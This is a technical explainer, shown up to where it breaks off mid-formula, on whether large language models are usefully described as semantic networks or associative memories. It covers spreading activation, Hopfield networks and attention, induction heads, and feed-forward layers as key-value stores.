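# Whether large language models can be usefully described as semantic networks or associative memories

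## What semantic networks, associative memories and transformers are

A large language model is a program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Nearly all of today's models, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, use a design called the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017. Engineers know every arithmetic step a transformer performs, but the steps use billions of numbers set by training, and what they do together is much harder to explain. Researchers have often used older ideas about memory to describe it.

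An associative memory is a system that stores pairs or patterns and returns the stored item that best matches a cue. A semantic network is a graph whose nodes are concepts and whose links are relations or associations between them. Some researchers hold that a transformer literally is an associative memory. Others say that concepts in a language model are linked and activate one another, as in a semantic network. Opponents of these views think that models compute over structured representations, which keep track of who did what to whom, and that describing models in terms of association leaves this out. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about what the terms mean, because psychologists used both terms for decades before anyone applied them to language models.

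### Semantic networks

The semantic network came out of early attempts to make computers understand English. Ross Quillian, a computer scientist, needed a format for the general knowledge that readers bring to a text. *Capturing Concepts in a Semantic Net* (Bell and Quillian, 1969) presented the format as both a practical way to store facts in a computer and a theory of long-term human memory. Each concept has one node, which consists of pointers to other nodes. The first pointer leads to a more general concept, so "man" points to "person" and "person" to "animal". Any further pointers lead to properties. "Thunder" points first to "noise" and then to the properties of being loud and following a flash of lightning.

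A program searches this network by starting from two concepts at once and following every pointer outward, one step at a time. It tags each node it reaches with the concept it started from. When it reaches a node already tagged with the other concept, it has found something the two concepts share, and it finds the closest shared node first. This is an early form of spreading activation, in which activating one node of a semantic network partly activates its neighbours. Later versions replaced the tag with a quantity that weakens as it spreads.

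Bell and Quillian acknowledged that the links alone could not draw inferences. From the stored fact that John employs Bill, a reader infers that John probably pays Bill. The network contains the information needed for that inference, but a separate routine has to draw it, and they wrote that people knew little about how to build such routines.

In 1969 the psychologist Allan Collins worked with Quillian to turn the format into a theory that experiments could test. In their hierarchy a canary is a bird and a bird is an animal. The network stores each property only at the highest level where it holds for everything below, so "can sing" is stored at the canary node and "has skin" at the animal node. Exceptions, such as the ostrich's inability to fly, are stored at the node of the exceptional concept. Confirming that a canary has skin should take a person longer than confirming that it can sing,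 because the person has to climb two "is a" links from the canary node to find the property.

Collins and Quillian showed people short sentences and timed how fast they pressed a button for true or false. Baylor University's *Semantic Memory and Lexical Decisions*, a teaching manual, puts the increase in response time at about 75 milliseconds for each level climbed, roughly the same for sentences about categories and sentences about properties. The result was appealing because response times seemed to reveal how memory is organized.

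Researchers soon found problems with this hierarchy. Kumar's (2020) review, *Semantic memory*, lists two findings that it could not explain. People confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that an ostrich is a bird, though each is one link from "bird". They are also slower to reject "a butterfly is a bird" than "a dolphin is a bird". A strict hierarchy also allows each concept only one parent, but a knife is a weapon, a tool and a utensil. O'Connor, Cree and McRae (2009) use that example in *Conceptual Hierarchies in a Flat Attractor Network* to explain why the theory had to change.

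Collins and Loftus (1975), in *A Spreading-Activation Theory of Semantic Processing*, gave up the strict hierarchy. Any node could link to any other, and links varied in strength, so "robin" could be linked more strongly to "bird" than "ostrich" is. Activation spreads from a node to its direct neighbours, then to theirs. This accounts for priming, the finding that one word speeds up the recognition of a related word. In the Baylor manual's illustration, a person takes about 600 milliseconds to recognise "nurse" as a word, but about 550 if "doctor" has just appeared. Building on the same idea, John R. Anderson (1983) added that the more paths lead out of a node, the less activation travels down each, so retrieval slows as more facts are linked to a concept.

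Links in a semantic network can be of two kinds, and the difference matters a good deal for language models. Typed links name the relation, such as "is a" or "has". Other links are bare association strengths, which record only how readily one concept brings another to mind. Later papers describe the 1975 theory both ways. *What Do Cognitive Networks Do?*, a paper on simulating word recognition, describes it as having labelled links, by which a fire engine is a vehicle and has the colour red. *Spreading activation in nonverbal memory networks* describes it as having links of different strengths, high between raspberry and blackberry and lower between raspberry and orange.

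Typed links permit inference. If a canary is a bird and birds have wings, then a canary has wings. A strong bare association between "canary" and "cage" permits no such inference, since a canary is neither a kind of cage nor a part of one. Evidence that related concepts activate each other inside a language model therefore supports, by itself, only the weaker kind of network, whose links are bare associations.

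### Associative memories

A person who has seen the Eiffel Tower in Paris will tend to think of it when someone mentions Paris. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce the field's vocabulary. "Paris" is the key, the Eiffel Tower is the value, and a later cue is the query. The query need not match the key exactly, so a misheard or half-remembered "Paris" can still bring the Eiffel Tower to mind.

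An associative memory is content-addressable: it retrieves by resemblance to the cue's content rather than by location number. Ordinary computer memory fetches whatever is stored at a numbered location, so even a nearly correct number returns the wrong item. *Semantically-correlated memories in a dense associative model* (Burns, 2024) distinguishes two uses of an associative memory. In auto-association, the cue is a damaged copy of the stored item and the memory restores the whole, as when someone recognises a song from a few notes. In hetero-association, the cue brings back a different item, as "Paris" might bring back the Eiffel Tower.

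Several mathematical versions of associative memory appeared in 1972. Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and James A. Anderson in the United States (not the Anderson of spreading activation) each described a matrix memory, which stores many pairs by adding them into a single grid of numbers. Nakano and Amari did related work that year, according to Burns's history. The best-known version is the network published by the physicist John Hopfield in 1982. Each pattern stored in the network corresponds to a low point in a landscape of possible states. Given a partial cue, the network moves downhill until it settles.

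These memories store all their items in the same numbers. Each pair stored in a matrix memory affects the whole grid, so no single part holds that pair in the way that one link in a semantic network connects "canary" to "bird". Because the pairs share the grid, keys that resemble each other interfere. Zhong and colleagues calculate that the simplest matrix memory recalls reliably only while the number of stored pairs is at most roughly the number of dimensions in each key.

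The two ideas can overlap. Burns's model is an associative memory with a graph built into it, so that recalling one pattern also partly recalls the patterns linked to it. O'Connor and colleagues used no graph. They trained a network that settles into stable states, as Hopfield's does, on 541 everyday concepts and 20 general categories such as "vegetable" and "tool". It represented all of them in one layer of 2,349 features, such as "has a pit" or "used for pounding nails", with no hierarchy and with every feature that named a category removed. The network still reproduced people's ratings of how typical a carrot or a pumpkin is of vegetables. It also reproduced an awkward result in priming, that a category name speeds up people's responses to typical and untypical members equally. A system can thus behave as though it had a hierarchy of concepts when nobody has built one into it, so anyone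 who infers a language model's internal structure from its answers could wrongly conclude that it contains one.

### What a transformer does with a prompt

Suppose a user types "The Eiffel Tower is in". The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word like "The" is usually a single token, while a rarer one like "Eiffel" may be split into several. For simplicity, the rest of this example treats each word as one token.

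Next the model looks up each token's embedding, a vector that represents the token and often has thousands of entries. The entries are learned in training, and nobody assigns them meanings. The model also encodes word order, by one of several methods, because reordering words can change what they mean. The vectors then pass through a stack of similar blocks, or layers, often dozens of them. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state, which starts out as the embedding and changes as it passes through the stack. Each block has two main parts.

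Attention is the part that moves information between tokens. It updates a token's hidden state with a weighted mixture of information from earlier tokens (and from the token itself). Three trained matrices turn each hidden state into a query, a key and a value. To update the last token, "in", the model compares its query $q$ with the key $k_i$ of every token so far, converts the results into weights $a_i$ that sum to one, and mixes the values $v_i$ in those proportions:

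$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors and $o$ is the output. If, for example, the scaled comparisons for "The", "Eiffel", "Tower", "is" and "in" are 0, 2, 3, 0 and 1, the weights are about 0.03, 0.23, 0.62, 0.03 and 0.08. Most of what reaches "in" then comes from "Tower" and "Eiffel". The model adds the result to the hidden state of "in". Each layer runs many such comparisons in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own matrices.

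The feed-forward layer, also known as the MLP, transforms each token's hidden state separately. In its plainest form it multiplies the hidden state $x$ by one trained matrix, sets all negative results to zero, and multiplies by another:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_2 \max(0, W_1 x)$$

The model adds this output to the hidden state as well. No information passes between tokens in this step, so what a feed-forward layer contributes to "Tower" depends only on that token's hidden state and the trained weights.

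After the final block, the model uses the hidden state of the last token to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. It converts the scores into probabilities in the same way that attention produces its weights. A well-trained model gives "Paris" a high probability and "Rome" a low one. A setting called temperature controls how the model chooses the next token. At a temperature of zero, it always outputs the most likely token, and higher values add randomness (Kinney, 2025, *LLM-Generated Semantic Networks Predict Semantic Priming Effects on Human Reaction Times*). The program appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the procedure for the next one.

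The prompt doesn't mention Paris, so the name has to come from the weights. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, reports one account of how the model retrieves it. In 2023 Mor Geva and colleagues blocked parts of a model one at a time while it answered factual questions. Their results suggested that early feed-forward layers add information to the hidden state of the subject, here the Eiffel Tower, and that attention in later layers then extracts the requested attribute. Researchers disagree about how far a single fact can be traced to a particular place in this process.

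Knowledge in a model's trained parameters is called in-weights, and information in the current prompt is called in-context. The two can conflict. If the prompt begins "In this story, thieves moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome", the weights make "Paris" more likely as the tower's location, while the context makes "Rome" more likely. Li and colleagues (2025), as reported by Jia and colleagues, define long-term memory as the parameters, and short-term memory as the hidden states plus the stored keys and values of the tokens so far. Zhong and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between the two parts of a transformer block. They say attention holds what the prompt has just supplied, such as a new person's full name, only until the run ends, while feed-forward layers hold lasting knowledge, such as a celebrity's name.

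That division is a little too simple, because the matrices that produce queries, keys and values are also trained weights, and they determine what attention can pick up. Jia and colleagues set out two hypotheses about where models store knowledge, one centred on the feed-forward layers and the other on attention.

### What the claim can mean, and how to test it

Someone who calls a language model an associative memory may mean that its equations are those of an associative memory, that the trained model behaves like one, or only that the term is a helpful metaphor. People who argue about this do not always notice which of these claims they are defending.

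The claim about equations is the most exact. Zhong and colleagues show that attention, without the step that makes the attention weights sum to one, has the form of a memory that stores the prompt's keys and values as pairs and takes the query as its cue. They treat the feed-forward layer in the same way, with the rows of one matrix as keys and those of the other as values. These results are algebraic, so they hold for any model weights, including the random ones a model has before training. Burns makes the related point that attention has the mathematical form of hetero-association but need not work that way. Since training shapes keys and values separately, a head could learn to return the same item it received, or some mixture. The equations therefore limit what kind of storage is possible but don't determine how a given model uses it.

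The claim about behaviour concerns a trained model as a whole. If it is right, the model should recall a fact from a damaged or reworded cue, mix up facts whose cues are alike, and do worse as more facts share a cue. These behaviours don't follow from the equations of a single layer, because a real model stacks dozens of layers, and the stack might do something that no single associative memory does. Observing them also wouldn't prove that the equations are responsible, because different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of answers, as O'Connor and colleagues' network illustrates.

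The metaphor is the weakest claim. Jia and colleagues liken a model's parameters to the neocortex, the brain's slow-learning store of general knowledge, and an external database to the hippocampus, which records particular events. They offer the comparison as a way of thinking about models, so no experiment could refute it, and researchers will keep it as long as it suggests things worth trying.

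One test of whether a description is useful is whether it predicts behaviour that nobody used in framing it. Semantic networks have a mixed record on this test. O'Connor and colleagues object that the classic theories have no mechanism that determines which nodes are linked or how strongly. They argue that a theorist can therefore adjust the links to fit almost any result, which may make the theory unfalsifiable. A theorist can avoid this problem by specifying the network before looking at the behaviour.

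Kinney did so with two versions of Gemini 1.5, a Google model from 2024. He asked the model to list relations among 4,988 words, built 32 networks from its answers under different settings, and compared them with nearly 424,000 human reaction times from an earlier priming experiment. In every network, people recognised words faster when the path between the two words was shorter, and networks from the smaller version of the model predicted the times better than those from the larger. These networks predict human behaviour, but they don't establish how the model stores its knowledge. The model wrote them out on request, and a system can do that without storing its knowledge as a semantic network, just as a person can draw a family tree without remembering their relatives as a diagram.

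Another test is whether the description guides interventions that work. If certain weights store the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris, an engineer should be able to alter those weights so that the model answers "Rome" when asked where the tower is, without changing its answers about the Colosseum. The edit should also change its answer about which country the tower is in from France to Italy. An edit that changed only one sentence would suggest that the engineer had found something narrower than the fact.

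The most demanding test of the description is whether it does better than a rival. The hierarchy of canaries and birds had a rival from the 1970s, the feature-comparison theory, on which people judge that an Airedale is an animal by checking whether Airedales have the features of animals. The dispute went unsettled for decades, partly because nobody could control what people already knew about dogs. Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic (2012), in *Semantic Memory Redux*, avoided this problem by teaching people invented material. In one experiment the hierarchy was implicit in a set of coloured shapes. Others taught nested categories of artificial bugs, or a tree of new categories. The hierarchy predicts slower responses for more distant links, but response times followed this pattern only in a fourth experiment, where people learned the hierarchy as bare pairs of category names. Murphy and colleagues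 concluded that people can store a hierarchy and reason through it, but find it hard and avoid it when they can, and that the results fit feature comparison better.

Collins and Quillian's theory had an early success with its 75 milliseconds, but a rival theory did better once someone tested them under conditions where their predictions differed. For language models, the main rival to the associative view is that they compute over structured representations. A prompt about the Eiffel Tower alone cannot distinguish between these views, since both allow for the answer "Paris". A better test is a prompt that describes two newly built towers and two cities and then asks where one of the towers stands. Both cities are associated with everything else in the text, so the model can answer reliably only through binding, that is, by keeping track of which city belongs to which tower.

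## Attention as recall by content

The claim that a language model is an associative memory is most exact when applied to attention. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020) introduces a new kind of Hopfield network whose recall step matches the attention formula except for one matrix. This match alone doesn't show how much trained models behave like associative memories.

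### From Hopfield's network to the attention formula

Hopfield's 1982 network consists of units with the value +1 or −1 and a connection between each pair. Storing a pattern strengthens the connections between units that have the same value in it and weakens the others. During recall, the units switch one at a time to the value their connections favour, and each switch lowers the network's energy, a single number computed from all the units and connections. Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, stored 18 random patterns in 400 units, flipped 28% of the units in one pattern and let the network run. The network recovered the pattern completely. After Hopfield's paper, physicists calculated that such a network can hold about 0.138 random patterns per unit, or 55 for 400 units. With more patterns than that, the network still settles, but into states that don't reliably match any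 stored pattern.

The limit comes from interference. The energy depends on the square of the state's overlap with each stored pattern, and many small overlaps can together outweigh one large one. In 2016 Krotov and Hopfield replaced the square with a higher power, and in 2017 Demircigil and colleagues replaced it with an exponential, so that the closest match counts for far more than the rest. With the exponential, $d$ units can store about $2^{d/2}$ patterns. These units still had only two values, though, and training a transformer requires quantities that vary smoothly. Ramsauer and colleagues therefore rewrote the energy for ordinary vectors:

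$$E(\xi) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp(\beta\, x_i\cdot\xi) + \frac{1}{2}\,\xi\cdot\xi + \text{constant}$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the stored patterns and $\xi$ is the network's state, which starts out as the cue. The first term is low when the state closely resembles at least one stored pattern, and the second stops the state from growing without limit. The number $\beta$, the inverse temperature, controls how strongly the best match dominates. Recall replaces the state with a weighted mixture of the stored patterns:

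$$\xi^{\text{new}} = \sum_i p_i x_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp(\beta\, x_i\cdot\xi)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta\, x_j\cdot\xi)}$$

The softmax function turns similarities into these weights. The update follows from the energy, whose gradient at $\xi$ is $\xi - \sum_i p_i x_i$, so a downhill step of size one lands exactly on the mixture.

Each term has a counterpart in attention:

| Hopfield network | Attention |
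|---|---|
| stored pattern $x_i$ | key $k_i$ of token $i$ |
| state $\xi$ | query $q$ |
| inverse temperature $\beta$ | $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the keys |
| weight $p_i$ | attention weight $a_i$ |
| returned mixture $\sum_i p_i x_i$ | $\sum_i a_i v_i$, with values in place of keys |

Only the last row needs adjusting. Ramsauer and colleagues multiply the returned mixture by another matrix, so their network returns transformed keys, whereas a transformer computes its values directly from the hidden states.

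Suppose a query has similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to three keys. At an inverse temperature of 1, the weights are about 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21, so the best match contributes less than half of the output. At an inverse temperature of 10, they are about 0.98, 0.02 and 0.00, and the output is almost exactly the value of the best match. The same formula can therefore produce either averaging or recall. A transformer's design fixes the inverse temperature, at 1/8 for 64-dimensional keys. To produce the sharper weights at that setting, the model would need similarities of 72, 40 and 8, so it would have to learn queries and keys that are larger in magnitude or better aligned. Training therefore mostly determines whether a head recalls or averages.

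### How well one step recalls

Ramsauer and colleagues prove that a single update is enough to retrieve a pattern when the stored patterns are well separated, meaning that each is much more similar to itself than to any other. The error shrinks exponentially as the separation grows. If several patterns lie close together, the network can settle on their average, and if no pattern stands out, it returns roughly the mean of everything stored.

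They also prove that the number of random patterns the network can store grows exponentially with the dimension, though the guaranteed number is small in low dimensions. In one of their examples, with 20 dimensions and a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, the formula gives about seven patterns.

Zhong and colleagues estimate a higher capacity by comparing the strength of the value being retrieved with the noise from all the others, assuming random keys and values. With exponential weighting and keys of length 64, the noise equals the signal at about 1.2 million stored pairs, compared with 64 for the plain matrix memory. Keys in a real prompt aren't random, and related tokens probably have similar keys, so a trained head should do worse. The gap between the two capacities is still large enough to explain why attention with softmax retrieves details from long prompts much better than versions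 without it.

Heads in trained models often don't use this capacity. Ramsauer and colleagues examined BERT, a 2018 Google model trained to fill in missing words, and counted how many tokens it took to make up 90% of each head's attention weight. In the first layer, most heads typically needed more than half of the tokens in the input. Heads that needed at most one token in 32 were common in the middle layers. A head that averages over more than half of its input is still carrying out the Hopfield update, but "recall" is a strained word for it. Ramsauer and colleagues suggested replacing such heads with an averaging operation that ignores what the tokens are and takes less computation.

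### Induction heads

A Hopfield network returns the item it has matched. To continue a text, a language model more often needs the item that came after the match, and some attention heads retrieve that item. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied these heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*.

Suppose a story introduces a character named Zorvan Pell, and a later sentence begins with "Zorvan". The model predicts "Pell" even though the name appears nowhere in the training data. It does this using two heads in different layers (again treating each word as one token). In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the hidden state of the next, so the hidden state of "Pell" contains the information that "Zorvan" came before it. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the second "Zorvan" that matches any token preceded by "Zorvan".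 It attends to "Pell" and raises the probability of "Pell" as the next token. The cue is the current token, the key is what came before a token, and the value is the token itself. This is hetero-association, and it takes two layers because the key has to contain information from a neighbouring position.

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where the model can't rely on memorised phrases. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one, and its output must make that token more likely.

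"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also proposes a larger hypothesis, that similar heads match tokens that are alike but not identical, and that this looser recall accounts for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as a prompt gets longer. The researchers followed 34 models through training and disabled heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads appeared early in training, at the same point as a sharp improvement in in-context learning. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted too. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models with feed-forward layers, the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning was only correlational.

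Induction heads are well established as a mechanism, but a large model's copying doesn't depend on them alone. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which Bansal and colleagues removed heads from a model, starting with those that copied least. The model's copying ability fell almost linearly from the first removals, which suggests that nearly all heads contribute to it.

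### How a model learns to recall

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, used associative memory to explain how induction heads form. They treat each weight matrix as a store of paired vectors, in the manner of the 1972 matrix memories:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^\top$$

Multiplying $W$ by a stored input $u_i$ returns the outputs $v_j$ linked to it, in proportion to the strengths $\alpha_{ij}$, as long as the inputs are nearly at right angles to one another. Random vectors with many dimensions meet that condition.

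An induction head needs three such memories. The first layer's key matrix links each position to the one before it. In the second layer, the key matrix links each token to the altered copy of it that the previous-token head leaves on its neighbour, and the output matrix links each retrieved token to the prediction of that same token. None of the three holds anything about Zorvan Pell. The weights hold general links that let the model use pairs it meets for the first time in a prompt. (Feed-forward layers, the subject of the next section, are the usual candidates for storing particular facts.)

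To watch these memories form, Bietti and colleagues generated sequences of characters with the letter statistics of Shakespeare. In each sequence, each of a few trigger characters was always followed by the same character, chosen for that sequence alone, so the model could learn the pairs only from the context. A two-layer transformer predicted the chosen characters with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same throughout training, and 95% when they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%. When the triggers stayed the same, the induction head responded only to them, as one would expect if the second layer had stored them individually.

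Bietti and colleagues then froze parts of a simplified model to find out what it had to learn first. It couldn't learn where to attend until it had learned the output links. Early in training, attention is spread almost evenly, so the model receives a mixture of the whole sequence. That mixture always includes the correct character, which is enough to train the output matrix. Once the output links exist, attending to the right place improves the predictions, so training can strengthen the links that direct attention. They proved that, in an idealised setting, three steps of training in this order are enough to produce an induction head.

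This is a stronger use of the associative view than the Hopfield equivalence, because it explains an order of events in training. But it relies on a heavily simplified model, with one head per layer, no non-linear feed-forward layer, and fixed random embeddings. Real embeddings change in training and come to reflect how tokens are related, so it is less safe to assume that stored inputs are at right angles.

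The three-step analysis predicts that if a model numbers positions from the start of the text, the link from each position to the previous one weakens in inverse proportion to the position number, so the model should overlook patterns late in a long sequence. In *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, Wang and Sato (2025) proved that encoding relative distance instead ("one token back") removes this weakness, and confirmed in experiments that such models succeed on sequences where the others fail. However, their simplified model stores the "one token back" link separately for each token, so it can't apply the link to tokens absent from its training data.

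### Where the equivalence is loose

A classical Hopfield network updates until it reaches a stable state, but an attention layer updates once and passes the result to layers with different weights. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) treats each attention or feed-forward step as a single downhill step on an energy function. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) argues that attention matches a more general Hopfield network only in the limiting case where some variables adjust instantly to the others. A transformer may well refine a retrieved item over many layers, but the proofs about reaching a stable state don't cover that process.

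The separation of keys from values is a bigger departure from Hopfield networks. According to *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024), the Hopfield update matches attention exactly for a single head whose projection matrices are the identity. Once values differ from keys, the output need not resemble any stored key, and the proof that each update lowers the energy no longer applies. The difference nearly disappears on some tasks. *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (2025) studies models that must clean up a noisy vector using other vectors in the prompt, which is the kind of auto-association Hopfield networks are designed for. Training drove the weight matrices close to multiples of the identity, and the trained attention step equalled one downhill step on a Hopfield-style energy. Attention is useful for predicting text, however, partly because keys and values can differ,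 as induction heads require.

Another difference is that a Hopfield network's stored patterns stay fixed while its state changes. In a transformer, every token supplies both a query and a stored key, and all the hidden states change from one layer to the next. *Hyper-SET* (2025) argues that the Hopfield update therefore describes one query evolving alone and leaves out the interaction among tokens. Each layer also adds the outputs of many heads, so no single energy function from the original construction governs the result.

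The model also rebuilds this memory for every prompt and normally keeps a separate entry for each token, whereas Hopfield's network and the matrix memories superimpose their items. Attention is therefore content-addressable but not a distributed store, and its errors occur when similar keys split the weight during retrieval.

### Recalling a whole document

Treating attention as recall of single items does not explain why attention averages over items. *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory* (Kawata and Suzuki, 2026) offers a theory in which this averaging has a purpose. It considers a prompt made of several very long documents. Each token has two parts, a tag shared by all tokens in its document and a content part that varies. The query carries one document's tag, and the task is to predict a number that depends only on that document, such as how positive its sentiment is.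 The model therefore has to recall the document's entire distribution of tokens.

In this construction, a feed-forward layer first computes a set of features for each token. Softmax attention then selects the document by giving nearly all its weight to tokens whose tag matches the query, which is recall by content. It averages the features of those tokens into a short numerical summary of the document, which a final layer uses to make the prediction.

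Kawata and Suzuki prove that a shallow transformer fitted to $n$ examples can reach an error of at most about

$$\exp\left(-c\,(\log n)^{\alpha/(\alpha+1)}\right)$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is larger when the documents' token distributions are smoother. This error falls more slowly than any fixed power of $n$. They also prove, under slightly different assumptions, that no method of any kind can improve on the exponent $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$. Transformers are thus about as good as anything can be at this form of recall, at least in principle. The theorem concerns the best-fitting transformer, and doesn't show that ordinary training would find it. It also requires tags that are clearly different from one another and very smooth distributions, and natural documents come with no such tags.

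### Replacing resemblance with exact matching

If attention works by recalling similar items, removing similarity should do damage. Brösamle (2026), in *Latest Exact Match Attention*, ran something close to this test. The method turns each query and key into a string of +1s and −1s and returns the value of the most recent earlier key that is identical to the query:

$$o_i = v_\ell, \qquad \ell = \max\{\,j < i : k_j = q_i\,\}$$

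If no key matches, the head returns zero. The computer can therefore store keys and values in an ordinary dictionary and look up the values directly. Since training needs smooth changes, Brösamle began with soft attention and gradually hardened it.

On pure recall, exact matching did better than soft matching. Tiny two-layer models read a list of token pairs, then had to give the second token of each pair when shown the first. After training on lists of only 8 pairs, the exact-match models were still almost perfect on lists of 4,096. The soft attention that training started from held up only to a few hundred pairs. Setting its smallest weights to zero largely restored its performance, so the errors came from the combined weight of many slight matches. The exact-match models had also formed a plain induction circuit, in which each position attends to at most one earlier token. When a list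 paired the same token with several partners, these models predicted the latest partner, while ordinary softmax models spread their predictions over the alternatives.

On natural text the result was reversed. Brösamle trained exact-match language models with up to 834 million parameters, and those with 77 million or more performed only as well as softmax models 55 to 57% their size. They were also clearly worse than softmax models at finding a number hidden in a long text and at completing rare phrases that had appeared earlier. But they retained distant phrases better than gated DeltaNet, which compresses the whole prompt into a fixed-size memory. At the longest distances, an earlier occurrence of a phrase multiplied the probability of the right completion by about eight for the exact-match model and about two for gated DeltaNet.

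The experiment is only weak evidence that natural language needs graded similarity, because about 10% of the largest model's heads never found a match, and Brösamle thinks the training method is part of the cause. Exact matching can still capture some similarity, since a model can learn to give related tokens the same string and therefore the same key. But a query that differs from a key in just one of 64 positions retrieves nothing.

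Brösamle also proved that exact-match transformers can simulate a word-RAM, a standard idealisation of an ordinary computer with addressable memory, if they can write out intermediate steps. A word-RAM can also simulate them, using an amount of computation per token that doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. A word-RAM program can store lists, trees and records of who did what to whom. A system whose attention only looks up values by key can therefore compute over structured representations, so showing that attention is an associative memory doesn't refute the rival view.

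## Feed-forward weights as a store of associations

Attention searches key-value pairs that come from the prompt, so any fact not in the prompt has to come from the trained weights. In the standard design, the feed-forward layer contains about two-thirds of the weights in each block, and many researchers think it stores facts as key-value pairs. Some mean that each hidden unit holds its own pair. Others mean that a single matrix holds many pairs added together, with no unit dedicated to any one pair.

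### One pair per hidden unit

The feed-forward formula, $W_2\max(0, W_1x)$, is equivalent to a weighted sum. If $k_i$ is the $i$-th row of $W_1$ and $v_i$ the $i$-th column of $W_2$, then

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i\,v_i,\qquad c_i=\max(0,\;k_i\cdot x)$$

The layer has $m$ hidden units, each with one key and one value. The hidden state $x$ is the cue, and the coefficient $c_i$ measures how strongly the cue matches key $i$. Attention has nearly the same form, but the feed-forward layer's key-value pairs stay the same for every prompt, and its coefficients don't have to sum to one.

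In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) examined what the keys and values of a trained model contain. The model had 16 layers and 247 million parameters, and was trained on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. Each layer had 4,096 hidden units, with one key-value pair per unit, for a total of 65,536 pairs. The researchers picked ten keys at random from each layer and computed how strongly each key matched every prefix of every sentence in the training data. Graduate students then read the 25 best-matching prefixes for each key and described any pattern that occurred in at least three of them.

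The students found at least one pattern for each of the 160 keys, and 3.6 per key on average. The patterns covered between 65% and 80% of the matching texts. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly superficial. For example, one first-layer key matched texts ending in the word "substitutes". From the tenth layer up, shared topics became more common, and a key in the last layer matched texts about television shows.

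Geva and colleagues interpreted each value by scoring it against the vocabulary, as the model does with its final hidden state. They then checked whether the top-scoring token was the next word in the text that best matched the corresponding key. This almost never happened in the first ten layers, but the agreement rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. Some values had much higher agreement. For one in layer 15, the top-scoring token was "part", which was the next word in 92% of its key's 50 best matches, including one that ended with "in large".

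These results are better evidence for a memory of text patterns than for a memory of facts. Most of the paper's examples, such as completing "in large" with "part", require knowledge of a phrase. The 3.5% rate is far above chance, but even in the upper layers, a value's top token usually differed from the word that followed its key's best match.

A layer also usually returns a blend of stored items rather than the single best match. On 4,000 new texts, between 10% and 50% of the pairs in a layer were active at once. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every value in the layer. The exceptions often involved a common word such as "the" or a text of fewer than five tokens. Geva and colleagues suggest that a single unit may store a whole pattern only if it is very frequent.

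### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

If a typical key matches three or four patterns, hidden units may be the wrong place to look for stored items. Many researchers now instead use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. They hope each feature stands for one thing.

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, compared these features with the hidden units themselves in five models. (Recent models multiply two matches together to get each coefficient, and Ye and colleagues treated the product as the unit's activation.) These are some of their scores for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model:

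| Measure | Hidden units | Sparse autoencoder | Untrained layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting when a feature is active from a written summary of it | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Detecting properties such as sentiment from a few features | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Splitting one concept across several features (lower is better) | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Separating correlated properties, such as gender and profession | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

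Ye and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders have little advantage over the units already in the model. But the last column suggests that several of these measures are weak. A layer with random weights, which has learned nothing, comes close to both methods on the first two. The autoencoder's clearest lead is on the fourth measure, which Ye and colleagues consider unstable.

One of them also examined 50 features of each kind without knowing where they came from, and found no clear pattern in 36 of the hidden units and 35 of the autoencoder's features. Geva and colleagues, by contrast, reported patterns in all 160 keys they examined. The models differ, but the earlier study also required a pattern to appear in only three of 25 texts, so the claim that every key has a recognisable meaning depends on a lenient test.

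Ye and colleagues also compared the layer's value vectors with those of a transcoder, a sparse network trained to imitate the whole feed-forward layer. Only 527 of the layer's 9,216 value vectors had a nearly parallel counterpart in the transcoder, and 41% had none that was even roughly similar. The transcoder may have split the layer's values into simpler parts, or it may have learned features that the model doesn't use. The experiment couldn't determine which. The two descriptions of the layer had similar scores for interpretability but give very different lists of what it stores.

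### Many pairs in one matrix

The other account goes back to the matrix memories of 1972, which add all their pairs into one matrix. Each pair contributes its outer product $v k^\top$, the grid of all products of an entry of the value with an entry of the key:

$$W=\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i k_i^\top$$

If all keys have length one, cueing with a stored key $k_j$ gives

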